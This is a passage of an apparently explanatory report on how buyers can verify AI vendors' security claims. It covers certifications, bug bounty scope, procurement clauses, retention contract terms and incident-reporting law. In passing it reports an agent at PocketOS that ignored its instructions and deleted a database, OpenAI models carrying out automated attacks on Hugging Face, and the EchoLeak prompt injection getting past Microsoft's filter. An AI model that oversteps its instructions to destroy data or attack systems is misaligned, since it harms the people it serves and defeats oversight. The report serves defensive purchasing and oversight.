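| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | Three years, with yearly audits | No | Deletion controls, if the vendor deems them relevant |
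| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Three years, with yearly audits | No | Only as part of managing AI data |
| Penetration test | Hired testers | The days of the test | Only if the vendor asks for them | Not usually |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Nobody outside the vendor | Date of the vendor's answers | No | Vendor's own answers |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Independent assessor | Tied to an ISO or SOC 2 check | No, assessors review controls | Review of controls |
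| AIUC-1 | Accredited auditor and the standard's owner | 12 months, with tests every three | Yes | Policy and evidence of a deletion process |

The vendor pays for the outside checks and chooses who carries them out, although under AIUC-1 it can choose only the auditor.

### Checks written for AI products

In a penetration test, a vendor hires people to attack its systems and report what they find. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a software security non-profit, advises testers to combine attacks on the model with conventional ones and to report any type of threat they did not test. A buyer who learns only that a vendor "passed a penetration test" can't tell whether the testers sent hostile emails to the vendor's AI assistant or just tried to break in through the login page.

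The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a scheme called STAR for AI. At Level 1, vendors answer a questionnaire about their AI security controls, and the alliance lists them in a public registry. According to the alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, no outside auditor is involved, though a vendor can earn an extra badge if its answers pass a software check.

Level 2 builds on an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report. When it launched in November 2025, it consisted of an ISO 42001 certificate, the completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. An outside body had therefore examined how the vendor managed AI, but the answers about specific AI controls were the vendor's own. The alliance now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment that includes those controls.

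AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what worries buyers of AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, owns the standard. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces it. The standard calls for attacks on the agent at least every quarter, such as prompt injection and simulated malicious tool use. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must continue the quarterly tests to keep it.

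The requirement covers testing, records and repairs, but its wording sets no maximum attack success rate. A buyer therefore can't learn from a certificate alone how often attacks succeeded. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by the security vendor Mindgard, reports that the tests use more than 5,000 scenarios. An agent that resisted 5,000 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

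Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is more concerned about AIUC's incentives. The company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also helps vendors close gaps before it tests them, according to a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's site. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models may run some of the products AIUC certifies.

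AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent failed. This gives them a reason to be strict with agents they insure, but they would lose no insurance money if an uninsured vendor's certified agent failed. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument about the developers of the most advanced AI, but proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would close this gap.

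AIUC discloses its commercial interest and writes that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also told the board that a provider's certificates do not show that a customer has set up its deployment properly.

### Who checks that a vendor deletes prompts?

Under AIUC-1, vendors should publish how long they keep customers' data and have technical controls that enforce the policy. The typical evidence of the policy is the vendor's terms of service or a similar document, according to myctrl.tools' *Establish input data policy*, which reproduces the standard's evidence list. The typical evidence of deletion is a screenshot of an automatic deletion script, the settings of a storage system, or a deletion log. A SOC 2 auditor can collect similar evidence if the vendor has put confidentiality in scope.

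Such evidence can show that the vendor has a process for deleting data from the storage it shows the auditor, but it is unlikely to reveal copies elsewhere. An auditor at MiniMax, for example, could have seen a genuine deletion script for the main database and missed the web addresses in the security logs. Dragos exposed those by planting links, and none of these schemes requires a test like that.

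### Delve and the near-identical reports

A certificate is also only as reliable as the people who issue it. The Tech (2026) reports that Delve, a startup that automates the paperwork for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million. In posts that circulated widely in early 2026, an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver alleged that Delve was selling fake compliance. The Tech describes DeepDelver as a former client, while Corporate Compliance Insights describes a group of former customers who had compared notes.

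The accusations draw on a leaked internal spreadsheet and leaked reports:

- Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors, with only the client's name and logo changed.
- Draft reports contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had submitted any evidence.
- Delve's "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign certification firms.
- Delve hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures that clients had never put in place, according to DeepDelver, in *Delve*.

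Delve denied misleading its customers and said its document templates were only starting points. It offered every customer a free new audit and penetration test. It also removed audit firms it considered substandard from its network, according to Observatorio Global's summary of a TechCrunch report. Delve co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. By April 4, Delve and Y Combinator had parted ways.

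Templates could explain much of the shared wording, since all SOC 2 reports assess companies against the same criteria, but not conclusions that an auditor wrote before seeing the evidence. Delve's decision to drop some audit firms suggests that part of the criticism was justified, but it doesn't prove fraud, and the accusers are anonymous.

TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) reported that LiteLLM had obtained both of its security certifications through Delve. By March 30, LiteLLM had dropped Delve and planned to certify again through another company, according to Digital Today. The attack came through a compromised security scanner, and Delve did not cause it. A careful auditor might have questioned LiteLLM's long-lived release keys. But SOC 2 lets companies choose many of their own controls, so a company with an honest report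 could have made the same mistakes.

Companies that relied on flawed certificates may face legal liability themselves, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). A vendor that has shown a flawed report to its customers could face liability even if it believed the report was sound.

Accounting firms already review one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for these reviewers as the volume of SOC 2 work grows. CertPro reports that the AICPA also planned to widen its oversight of reviews involving SOC 2 from June 1, 2026. Some accountants have warned that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten quality, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Even honest firms have an incentive to be lenient, because a vendor that dislikes a demanding auditor can hire another one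 the next year.

### Do certified vendors suffer fewer breaches?

At least three vendors with credentials have had publicly known security failures:

| Company | Credential | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | SOC 2 and ISO 27001, through Delve | Attackers published malicious versions, March 2026 |
| Microsoft | STAR for AI Level 2, announced November 2025 | Copilot processed emails that customers had excluded, January 2026 |
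| Anthropic | ISO 42001 certificate, in the public registry by November 2025 | Cathedral's agents reached business systems in an authorised test, October 2026 |

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft among the first companies to reach Level 2, and an earlier announcement from the Alliance listed Anthropic's certificate. Of these incidents, only the attack on LiteLLM was a criminal breach. Microsoft's failure was a coding error, and its certificate applies to Copilot only if Copilot was in scope. Anthropic's certificate covered its management of AI, but the weaknesses were in business software it had bought. The list is also incomplete, because accounts of a breach often don't mention the victim's certificates.

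Even a complete list of breaches at certified vendors could not show that certificates fail. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 vendors hold a certificate, and that certification cuts the yearly risk of a breach from 4% to 2%. On average, 19 certified vendors and two uncertified ones would suffer a breach each year. About 90% of the breached vendors would hold a certificate, even though certification had halved their risk.

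A fair study would also have to account for which companies seek certificates. A vendor with a large security team can pass an audit more easily, and would probably suffer fewer breaches even if it were never audited. This makes certificates look more effective than they are. A vendor that handles banks' data may get certified because its customers insist, but it also attracts more attackers, which makes certificates look less effective. The sizes of these two effects are unknown.

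IBM's data on access controls indirectly support some of what auditors check. But the data are evidence for the controls, which a company can adopt without an audit, and they come from businesses that use AI, not specifically from the vendors that sell it.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a direct study would need about 1,140 certified vendors and as many uncertified ones, each observed for a year. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of how companies handle reports of flaws, drew only 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. A direct study would therefore need several years of data or a wider range of software companies. Insurers may be better placed than academics to do it, since claims can reveal losses that never become public. AIUC could compare certified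 agents with uncertified ones only if it insured both.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether certified AI vendors suffer fewer breaches.

### What bug bounties cover

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders only when they report flaws, which gives them a better incentive than auditors, who get paid whatever they conclude. However, the vendor still decides which flaws count, known as the programme's scope, and how serious each one is.

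Piao, Li and Woods looked on company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for each of the 264 vendors' reporting rules. They found that 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% (96 companies) had no public way to report a flaw. About a quarter of those 96 did publish some security information.

Only 18% of the vendors (48) mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products in their rules. Among companies that make models, 48% did. The share of policies that accepted each type of report varied widely:

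| Type of report | Policies that named it | Policies that accepted it | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

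These percentages are based on small numbers. The 71% for prompt injection is ten of the 14 policies that named it, so fewer than 4% of the 264 vendors expressly said they would accept reports of it.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them, though. Cursor's policy didn't mention them, but the company had fixed a prompt injection flaw in its agent. Two large bounty platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have added AI categories to their forms, so researchers can submit such reports to vendors whose rules don't mention AI, but they can't be sure that the vendor will accept them. Only seven vendors excluded AI reports outright, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

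Vendors that accept reports of AI flaws seem to take them seriously, judging by the rewards. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for other flaws.

### How the rules compare with reported incidents

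The study also compared vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, matching 320 of 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024 to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the matched incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The policies concentrated on technical flaws such as data leaks, broken permissions and model theft.

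This gap is weak evidence that vendors are paying for the wrong things. Newsworthy cases, such as a chatbot's offensive remark, are more likely to enter the database than permission flaws that vendors quietly repair. Bounties are also poorly suited to biased answers, which may have no single fault to fix. The incident data end before the EchoLeak disclosure, the Replit deletion and the Drift theft, all in the summer of 2025, so they omit many of the cases that matter most to business buyers.

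Piao and colleagues also conclude that vendors changed their rules after researchers and the press began reporting problems. This seems right overall, since the earliest policy change they found dates from December 2018, while the incidents go back to the early 2010s. However, the 2020 date they give for the software company Asana listing prompt injection looks doubtful, because the term came into use only in 2022.

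### The vendors' case for refusing some reports

As of August 2025, large vendors gave several reasons in their rules for excluding AI-related reports. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Amazon saw "no clear application security impact" in problems such as hallucination. Meta excluded results that researchers could not reproduce consistently, and GitHub accepted some low risks to keep its product usable.

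Google's first argument is strong for a simple chat assistant, because tricking one into writing a rude poem doesn't harm anyone else's data. It is weaker for a business agent that can reach other people's records. Some vendors make a similar distinction. One accepts certain reports only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data, and five make exceptions to their exclusions for demonstrable harm. Prompt injection through a stranger's email can cause such harm, which may help explain why vendors accepted it far more often than jailbreaking.

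Meta's requirement is understandable too, since staff can't verify a result that never recurs. But an attack that works only occasionally is still useful to a criminal who can keep sending it. A vendor could ask researchers for the attack's success rate over many attempts instead of a result that recurs every time.

OpenAI gave the most far-reaching reason, arguing that flaws in a model are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" because a repair may take a good deal of research. It accepted reports of such flaws through a separate, unpaid channel. Anthropic was more optimistic and extended its bounty to attacks on its models' safeguards. Piao and colleagues read such statements from OpenAI and Google as an admission that vendors are selling products they can never fix, or at least not directly.

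OpenAI is right that no single patch can stop a model from following malicious instructions, but a report can still lead to a useful fix. Microsoft, for example, fixed flaws in Copilot after reports from Varonis and Cato.

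## What should a buyer ask for?

Certificates don't cover many of the ways AI products fail, so buyers also need contract terms, tests and precautions of their own. Several governments and standards bodies have published guidance on this. The binding rules described here apply to purchases by the US federal government. Other buyers can copy the wording if their vendor accepts it.

### What US agencies must put in their contracts

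In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending, issued rules for how agencies buy AI. The rules, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (memorandum M-25-22), cover contracts that agencies put out to tender from about the end of September 2025, and older contracts when agencies renew them. They do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

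The firmest rules concern testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the data the product will handle. The vendor should not see the test data, because it could then tune the product to pass. The vendor must also give the agency enough access and time for testing. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but must then, where practical, ask for results detailed enough for someone else to check. Vendors cannot stop an agency from sharing results internally, but they may still be able to stop it from publishing them, though publishing would help other buyers.

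The rules on data are less strict. Agencies must include terms on data use in their contracts. OMB says these terms should permanently bar vendors from training commercially available AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent, and should let vendors keep data only when "reasonably necessary" for the contract. That retention standard is looser than zero data retention (ZDR). Together AI, which collected samples of prompts for routine software testing, might have argued that the samples were reasonably necessary to run its service.

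OMB only encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version. It also asks agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

M-25-22 has two gaps that matter for security. It does not mention prompt injection, so an agency could comply by testing only whether the product's answers are accurate. It also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Products that people use mainly for their AI are probably not exempt, but an agency could argue either way about an office assistant.

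The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has addressed the second gap in its own contracts. Its clause for large language models took effect on October 19, 2026, and expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government may run its own automated tests of a model's safety, among other things, and may suspend the model's use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting click-through terms.

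GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that it can apply before formal rulemaking and can also rescind. One of the clause's deadlines is weak because it gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or performance. If the week runs from the change itself, a vendor could loosen a filter and wait nearly a week to tell the agency.

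### Advice that any company can use

The main government guidance on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued it jointly on May 1, according to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026). It recommends never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. TinyFish, in its newsletter, interprets this as advice to "design for recovery, not correctness".

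All of this advice is sound, but few companies will follow it exactly. Searching a finance director's email is a sensitive task, so a company that took the advice literally would not let an assistant do it. The agencies' emphasis on reversibility is easier to apply, and the record supports it. Railway's 48-hour delay did not cover the request that deleted PocketOS's database. Railway has since extended the delay to such requests, and the delay has preserved data that customers told Railway's software to delete.

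A buyer can make ETSI's baseline standard for AI security binding on a vendor by naming it in their contract. ETSI, a European standards organisation, built the standard on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the first version had 13 principles, divided into 72 items that a company can track from design to retirement. The current version is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard in its own *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

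European public bodies can also use model clauses for buying AI, which a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. One set covers high-risk systems and a lighter set covers others. The clauses are optional, and they leave liability to the rest of the contract.

Private companies more often send vendors a questionnaire. The one behind the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI scheme is convenient because many vendors' answers are already public. But a vendor can truthfully answer that it has a deletion policy even if a security tool copies parts of prompts elsewhere.

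### Better questions

Buyers who ask the usual questions get evidence that a policy or feature exists. Most of the documented failures happened at vendors that could have supplied such evidence.

| Assurance | Usual question | Evidence it produces | Documented case | Better question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data handling | Do you keep our prompts or train on them? | A policy | Might have revealed that ZDR was off by default at Together AI, but not that MiniMax logged web addresses | Which systems record any part of a prompt, including security logs? |
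| Access rules | Does the assistant respect our permissions and labels? | Product documentation | Would have missed Copilot's use of labelled emails | Can we test labelled decoys in every feature, before launch and after updates? |
| Filters | Do you block prompt injection? | An average block rate | Would have missed EchoLeak, which got past Microsoft's filter | How often does an attacker who adapts succeed within 100 attempts on the product as we will use it? |
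| Agent limits | Does the agent ask before it deletes anything? | A description of approval settings | Would have missed the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent ignored its instructions | If the agent ignores its instructions, what can its key delete, and how do we get it back? |
| Suppliers | Who are your subprocessors? | A list of contracted firms | Would have missed Context.ai, which one Vercel employee had connected | Which apps and software can reach our data, with or without a contract? |
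| Independent checks | Do you have SOC 2 or ISO 42001? | A report or certificate | Would have missed LiteLLM's long-lived release keys | What did the testers attack, when, and what succeeded? |

A vendor can answer even a better question wrongly in good faith. Microsoft presumably did not know that Copilot was ignoring labels in two mail folders until customers complained. Any customer could have found that fault in five minutes with a labelled draft, which is why the question about labels includes a request for permission to test.

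The question about filters is reasonable because Anthropic and OpenAI already publish attack success rates over repeated attempts for their own models. A company that builds an assistant on one of those models should be able to measure its own product the same way. If it can't, the buyer knows that nobody has measured the product.

### "We do not retain your prompts" as a contract clause

This promise leaves a lot open. "Retain" may not cover a log that a security tool writes, "prompts" may not cover a web address taken out of one, and "we" may mean only the first of several companies that receive the request. A buyer could replace it with these terms, though a lawyer would have to fit them to local law:

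1. **Definition.** "Customer Content" means prompts, files, responses and any part of them, including web addresses, wherever the vendor records them. The vendor will hold Customer Content only in working memory, and only until it has sent the response.
2. **Exceptions.** The vendor may keep Customer Content only in the cases listed in Schedule A, which states what it keeps, who can read it and for how long. If a court orders the vendor to keep more, it will tell the customer within 72 hours, unless the law forbids this.
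3. **Subprocessors.** Only the companies named in Schedule B may receive Customer Content, and each has accepted these terms. The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it adds one, and the customer may then cancel without charge.
4. **Testing.** The customer may put decoy secrets in its own prompts and monitor their use. Twice a year, an independent auditor may search the vendor's logs, backups and security systems for decoys that the customer names.
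5. **Notice.** The vendor will tell the customer within 72 hours of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that it or a company in Schedule B has broken these terms. It will list the dates and requests affected.
6. **Remedy.** If the vendor or a company in Schedule B breaks these terms, the customer may cancel and recover unused fees. The vendor will also pay the customer's losses, including lost business, up to three times the yearly fee.

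The definition is deliberately wide. MiniMax said its monitoring system had recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, so under a narrow definition it could argue that it had kept no prompts. GSA's final clause would be a poor model here, because its definition of data outputs leaves out "technical system-level generated information". GSA's idea of "government usage context" is more useful because it covers records that reveal how the government works, even if they contain none of its documents. A law firm might want the same protection for a log showing that it asked forty questions about one company in a week.

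The list of exceptions can be short, as OpenAI's published list for ZDR shows. A vendor that wants to keep logs for 30 days to detect abuse would have to put that in Schedule A, so the buyer would see that it was not buying zero retention. The sentence on court orders would have mattered to small firms on ChatGPT's Team plan, whose deleted conversations OpenAI had to preserve in 2025.

Schedule B deals with forwarding. Under this clause, Novita could not have sent a customer's requests to MiniMax's own servers unless MiniMax was on the list. *Zero Should Mean Zero in ZDR* (Sharma, 2026) argues that a firm selling an AI product owes its customers the ZDR it promised, "whether the model companies do or not". Sharma is chief executive of Skyflow, which sells data protection, but the point is right. Sellers may resist the clause because, when a model company changes its retention terms, the ZDR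 promised for every product built on its models may no longer be true.

A buyer could ask for the right to plant decoys, or canary tokens, which work best against routine misbehaviour. *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, part of an AI framework from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends a similar approach and treats any alert as the start of an incident investigation. MiniMax's systems opened links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked private. If each planted link had the same independent chance of being opened, three links would reveal the practice 96% of the time (1 − (1/3)³).

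Decoys are much worse at catching intruders who have access only briefly. Suppose an intruder copies everything a provider receives for two hours. A customer who plants one decoy a day at a random time has about an 8% chance (2 ÷ 24) of having it stolen, and the decoy will reveal the theft only if the intruder uses it. A customer who plants one every hour is certain to have at least one stolen.

Decoys can't expose a vendor that stores prompts but never accesses them, so the clause also lets an auditor search the vendor's systems for the decoys. This is a stricter test than reviewing the deletion scripts and screenshots that auditors usually collect, because the customer knows exactly what should be missing. But an auditor can search only the systems the vendor discloses.

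The 72-hour deadline matches the one in GSA's clause. It would have done little at first for customers of the three providers where Dragos found intruders, because none of the providers knew the intruders were there. A notice deadline limits how long a vendor can stay silent, but it doesn't make the vendor search harder for intruders.

The remedy is the term a vendor is most likely to refuse. If a customer that pays $200,000 a year loses $5 million in business after a leak and spends $450,000 replacing credentials, the usual cap lets it recover about 4% of its loss. Under this clause it could recover $600,000, or 11%. But if one intruder reached 1,000 such customers, the vendor could owe $600 million on revenue of $200 million. A small provider would go bankrupt before paying that much, so a buyer might do better to accept a lower limit backed by insurance.

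### Can buyers get these terms?

Contracts between companies are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how often vendors accept terms like these. The best public record of such bargaining is the history of GSA's clause, but GSA has far more leverage than an ordinary company.

GSA published a draft AI clause in March 2026 that would have overridden sellers' own commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). It published a second draft in June. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called some of the duties on developers of open-weight models "unworkable".

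The sellers won several changes. The final clause no longer applies to AI that contractors use only internally, and its duties apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. GSA also capped what a contractor pays to decommission a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. But GSA kept the override of sellers' terms and strengthened its right to suspend a model, which in the June draft lasted only until the vendor fixed the problem. A 72-hour reporting deadline was also in the June draft, according to PubKGroup.

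In November, GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts with thousands of sellers. If GSA reported how many sellers accept the clause, buyers would have a rare public measure of what vendors will agree to.

A small company can't bargain like this. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends borrowing the clause's structure for a private contract renewal, including notice of model changes and the chance to test the replacement, but "without assuming GSA's bargaining power". A small buyer could start with the terms that cost a vendor least, such as a list of exceptions, notice of new subprocessors and permission to plant decoys. Higher liability and audits cost much more. Some protection needs no negotiation. For example, Together AI now turns on ZDR by default for new accounts, and OpenAI lets API customers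 apply for it.

Another objection is that questionnaires turn into paperwork, and a hypothetical example supports it. Suppose a third of vendors have weak deletion controls, and 90% of those vendors and 95% of the others answer "yes, we delete prompts". A yes then lowers the buyer's estimate that the vendor is weak only from 33% to 32%. Now suppose a test with decoys exposes half of the weak vendors and never flags a sound one. A pass lowers the estimate from 33% to 20%. A buyer with limited time would learn more from one such test than from another hundred questions to which nearly every vendor answers yes.

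Tests can cause legal trouble, though. A customer that puts a fake password in its own prompt is probably just using the service, but sending hostile emails to its own assistant may breach terms that forbid attempts to get around safeguards. About a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no public way to report a flaw. The buyer should therefore get written permission that limits tests to its own accounts and to fake data. It can cite M-25-22 as a precedent, since that memo requires vendors to give agencies access for evaluation. A vendor may fairly refuse tests that could slow its service or expose another customer.

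### What a buyer can do alone

A company can take many precautions without asking its vendor. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organisations give agents only the permissions their tasks need, require human approval for high-impact actions, log what agents do and test them regularly. These measures at least partly address most of the failures in the table.

Narrow permissions limit what a successful attack can take. If a company doesn't connect its board's mailboxes to Copilot, an email like the one in EchoLeak can't extract their contents, even if Microsoft's filters fail. The company loses some of what it paid for, so it makes sense to decide this mailbox by mailbox.

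Separate credentials work in a similar way. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful key in an unrelated file. A company can keep such keys out of folders its agents can open, and give each agent its own account. An investigator can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's, and an administrator can shut off the agent without locking out the employee.

Backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials can't access them, and somebody has to check that they work. The nightly test restore that Grigorev set up after losing the DataTalks.Club database does both.

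A company's own log of the prompts it sends is useful when a vendor reports a leak. After Together AI's notice about prompts from June and July, a customer with a log could look up which passwords and client names it had sent in those months, while a customer without one would have to guess. The log is also another copy of confidential text that a thief could steal, so the company should restrict access to it and delete old entries. The company can also send less confidential text to the vendor by using a filter that removes credentials from prompts or blocks documents carrying a hidden marker.

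How much these precautions help is uncertain. IBM's 2026 survey allows a rough estimate for one of them, access controls on AI systems. Its figures imply that about 32% of organisations without such controls had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with them. If the controls explained the whole gap, extending them to every organisation would have reduced the number with an AI breach from about 126 to 25. The true effect is probably smaller, since the survey can't separate the effect of these controls from that of a company's other good habits.

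A large company could get better evidence by introducing separate agent credentials in randomly chosen departments first. Serious incidents are too rare to compare over a few months, but the company could count blocked deletions and refused requests for data, which should be far more common.

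## Who can hold vendors to their assurances?

A vendor that breaks a security promise may have to answer to a regulator that polices deceptive claims, report the failure to a public authority, or defend a lawsuit from a customer. US regulators have ordered several companies to correct false claims but have seldom made them pay much. Reporting laws work best for stolen personal data and miss many of the AI failures on record. Customers who sue face the liability caps in their contracts.

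### False claims about security and AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements mislead buyers, and it need not prove that anyone meant to deceive. In January 2024, it warned companies that rent out AI models that breaking promises about customers' data could be illegal. These FTC cases suggest how it might treat such a promise:

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to do | Payment |
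| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoom, video calls, 2020 | It advertised end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could open meetings | Run a security programme, with outside assessments every two years | None |
| Blackbaud, software for charities, 2024 | Its security was weak, and it kept former customers' data for years longer than necessary | Delete data it doesn't need and stop misstating its retention practices | None to the FTC |
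| Verkada, security cameras, 2024 | It promised strong security, but an intruder watched customers' cameras | Run a security programme | $2.95 million, over its marketing emails |
| Evolv, weapons scanners, 2024 | It exaggerated what its AI scanners could detect | Let some schools cancel their contracts | None |
| accessiBe, website software, 2025 | It claimed its AI could make any website meet accessibility standards | Stop making claims without evidence | $1 million |
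| Workado, AI-text detector, 2025 | It claimed 98% accuracy, but a test on general text found 53% | Hold evidence for its accuracy claims | None |

US law sets no fine for most first-time deceptive claims, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds in court. A company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation, so an order mainly deters a second offence.

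The Blackbaud case is the closest to a broken promise of zero data retention (ZDR), because it concerned a business supplier that kept data too long. The FTC could check such a promise against the vendor's logs, but a vague phrase such as "enterprise-grade security" would be much harder to disprove. In the Workado case, the FTC tested a percentage in an advertisement, and it could likewise ask AWS for the evidence behind the "up to 88%" figure for its guardrail filters.

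State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and they sometimes obtain more money. Blackbaud paid $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia over the same breach. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure. A similar requirement for attack success rates would give buyers much of the information that vendors now leave out of their marketing.

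None of these cases involved prompt injection or an AI agent that exceeded its limits. The FTC has also become more cautious about AI enforcement. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, though that order concerned fake reviews customers could write with the tool, not a false claim by the company.

### Who must report an incident

A deception case usually starts only after someone has found the problem. Reporting laws are meant to bring problems to the authorities sooner:

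| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation responsible for the data. Its vendor must tell that organisation | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of it | Usually nothing, but the organisation must tell the people affected if the risk is high |
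| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread cases | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | No routine publication |
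| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 11, 2026 | The maker of software or a device | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report later | No routine publication, but the maker must tell affected users |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly summary, due from January 2027 |

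The GDPR has the broadest scope, but it puts the main duty on the vendor's customers. If an intruder copied prompts from a vendor with 1,000 European business customers, regulators could receive up to 1,000 notices repeating what the vendor told its customers, and none from the vendor.

The AI Act's duty for high-risk systems has had little effect so far. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, but usually not ordinary AI office assistants.

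The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, such as a coding agent that runs on a laptop. It mostly leaves out services that people use only through a browser, unless they are part of a product. It also does not require vendors to report flaws that nobody has exploited.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is aimed at catastrophes. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, puts the law's threshold for catastrophic harm at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Stolen model weights or a loss of control are also reportable, but only if someone dies or is injured. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

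In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. They carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reports. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. People learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. But EU rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

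In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) attributes partly to SB 53's example.

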